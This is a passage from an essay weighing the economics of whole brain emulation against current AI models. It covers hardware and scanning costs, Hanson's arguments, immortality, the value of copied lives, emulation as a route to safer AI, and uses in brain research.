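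Hanson suggests that emulated workers who stop being useful could retire to a slower speed, assuming that an emulation running at half the speed needs half the hardware. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that this may be wrong because running more slowly reduces the computing power an emulation needs, but not the memory. In the estimate used here, memory already determines the number of chips, so a retired emulation running at a tenth of normal speed would need nearly as many chips as before but experience a tenth as much subjective time.

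### Competition from AI built for the job

Capable AI systems already exist, and nobody simulated a brain to build them. Hanson's 1994 scenario assumed that AI would be so hard that uploads came first. In the io9 interview, Hanson estimated from conversations with AI researchers that machines would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas. Progress has been far faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. It also reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is as much as F in the worked example, so the AI industry could afford a first emulation if it saw a reason to make one.

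On price, there is little reason to run the copies. djbinder considers a 2,000-word memo, which a leading AI model can write for a few cents. At $40,000 an hour, an emulated expert who took four hours to write it would cost $160,000 to run. Matching the AI model's price would require cutting that cost by a factor of roughly two to five million, even with F and R left out. The mathematical results mentioned earlier each cost a few thousand dollars in tokens. Spending $5,000 would run an emulation for seven and a half minutes at $40,000 an hour, or about 36 hours at $140 an hour.

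djbinder expects distilled emulations to lose this competition too. Evolution had to build the brain out of living cells, with learning methods that chemistry allows, and much of the brain's activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with office work. A distilled model that faithfully reproduced a person's thinking would inherit those inefficiencies. Engineers could leave out whatever a job did not require, but the more they left out, the closer they would come to an ordinary AI system that happened to have an unusually expensive source of training data.

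Hanson argues the other side in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He notes that new technologies often don't fully replace old ones, since people still walk despite cars and build with wood despite steel. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expects brains to remain better at some of it for a long time. Their main handicap today is slow biological hardware. Emulations would run on the same chips as other software, so he expects them to win back many jobs that people had lost to computers. He gives an 80% chance that *The Age of Em* will prove a useful guide.

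Even if emulations and AI models run on the same kind of chip, an emulation may need many more of them. djbinder estimates that 20,000 H100s could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An emulation would therefore have to be simplified by a factor of 1,250 to 2,500 just to match an AI model's hardware, and it would then have to do better work. Hanson's argument also assumes that AI will improve gradually, by accumulating many specific tools. General-purpose language models have since taken on a wide range of mental work at once, which weakens the case that the variety of mental work alone will preserve the brain's share of it.

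### Reasons to copy a particular person

There is therefore little reason left to simulate and copy a brain to get useful mental work. The method could still produce a mind that continues or closely resembles a particular human being, and people have several reasons for wanting one.

One goal is immortality, which *Everything and More* lists among those people have proposed for whole brain emulation, along with human-level AI and superintelligence. Copying does little to make this affordable, because someone who wants to live on needs only one copy. If it runs continuously for 50 years, H is 438,000 hours, and a $10 billion first simulation adds about $23,000 to the cost of each hour. Emulating other people too would spread the cost of research. djbinder thinks working out the rules by which neurons change could be close to a one-time expense for the whole field, since most differences between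 people lie in the wiring. But each person would still need a scan, which djbinder estimates would cost $4 billion with improved microscopes, or about $9,000 an hour over the same 50 years.

Someone might also create emulated lives because they think a good life is worth having. Copying one person would be the cheapest way to do that, but Kent asks whether a million identical lives are worth more than one. In Kent's example, a woman called Alice lives the same happy life repeatedly on isolated computers, and no copy knows about the others. Kent doubts that the repetitions add as much value as different lives would, and considers the possibility that they add none. Small random differences between the copies should not change the answer much. Kent's doubt would not apply to copies who meet different people and do different work, since their lives would soon differ.

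Some also hope that emulation could make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes it as a possible source of software intelligence that shares human values because it comes from human brains. To reduce the danger from other AI, emulation would have to arrive in time and not create new risks. djbinder is doubtful on both points. Even after AI could do nearly all the intellectual work, a human emulation would probably take more than a year, because neurons grown for experiments need months to mature and a scan also takes months. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might behave as though it were drunk or insane. djbinder adds that researchers can already inspect the internal states of language models and interview living people.

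*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but a partly successful project would mostly teach AI companies how to build more capable systems. djbinder thinks this effect would be tiny because neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI, and estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

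The safety case for emulation also conflicts with large reduction factors. People who want a mind they can trust have the best reason to choose an emulation over ordinary AI, but they can accept the least simplification. An employer can tolerate a copied accountant who has lost an interest in music, but these people must preserve the mind's values and judgement, including in situations that rarely come up. Preserving its skills may not be enough, since compressed language models can keep their skills while losing their habit of refusing harmful requests.

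Emulations used for brain research would not have to compete with AI. Schons argues that they would combine the biological realism of a nervous system with the ease of manipulating a computer model, which would help scientists study disease and consciousness. Researchers could also make two identical copies, give a simulated drug to one, and compare them. Such experiments need only a few copies for short periods, so scientists might pay $40,000 an hour for them. Simplifying the model could remove the mechanism they wanted to study.
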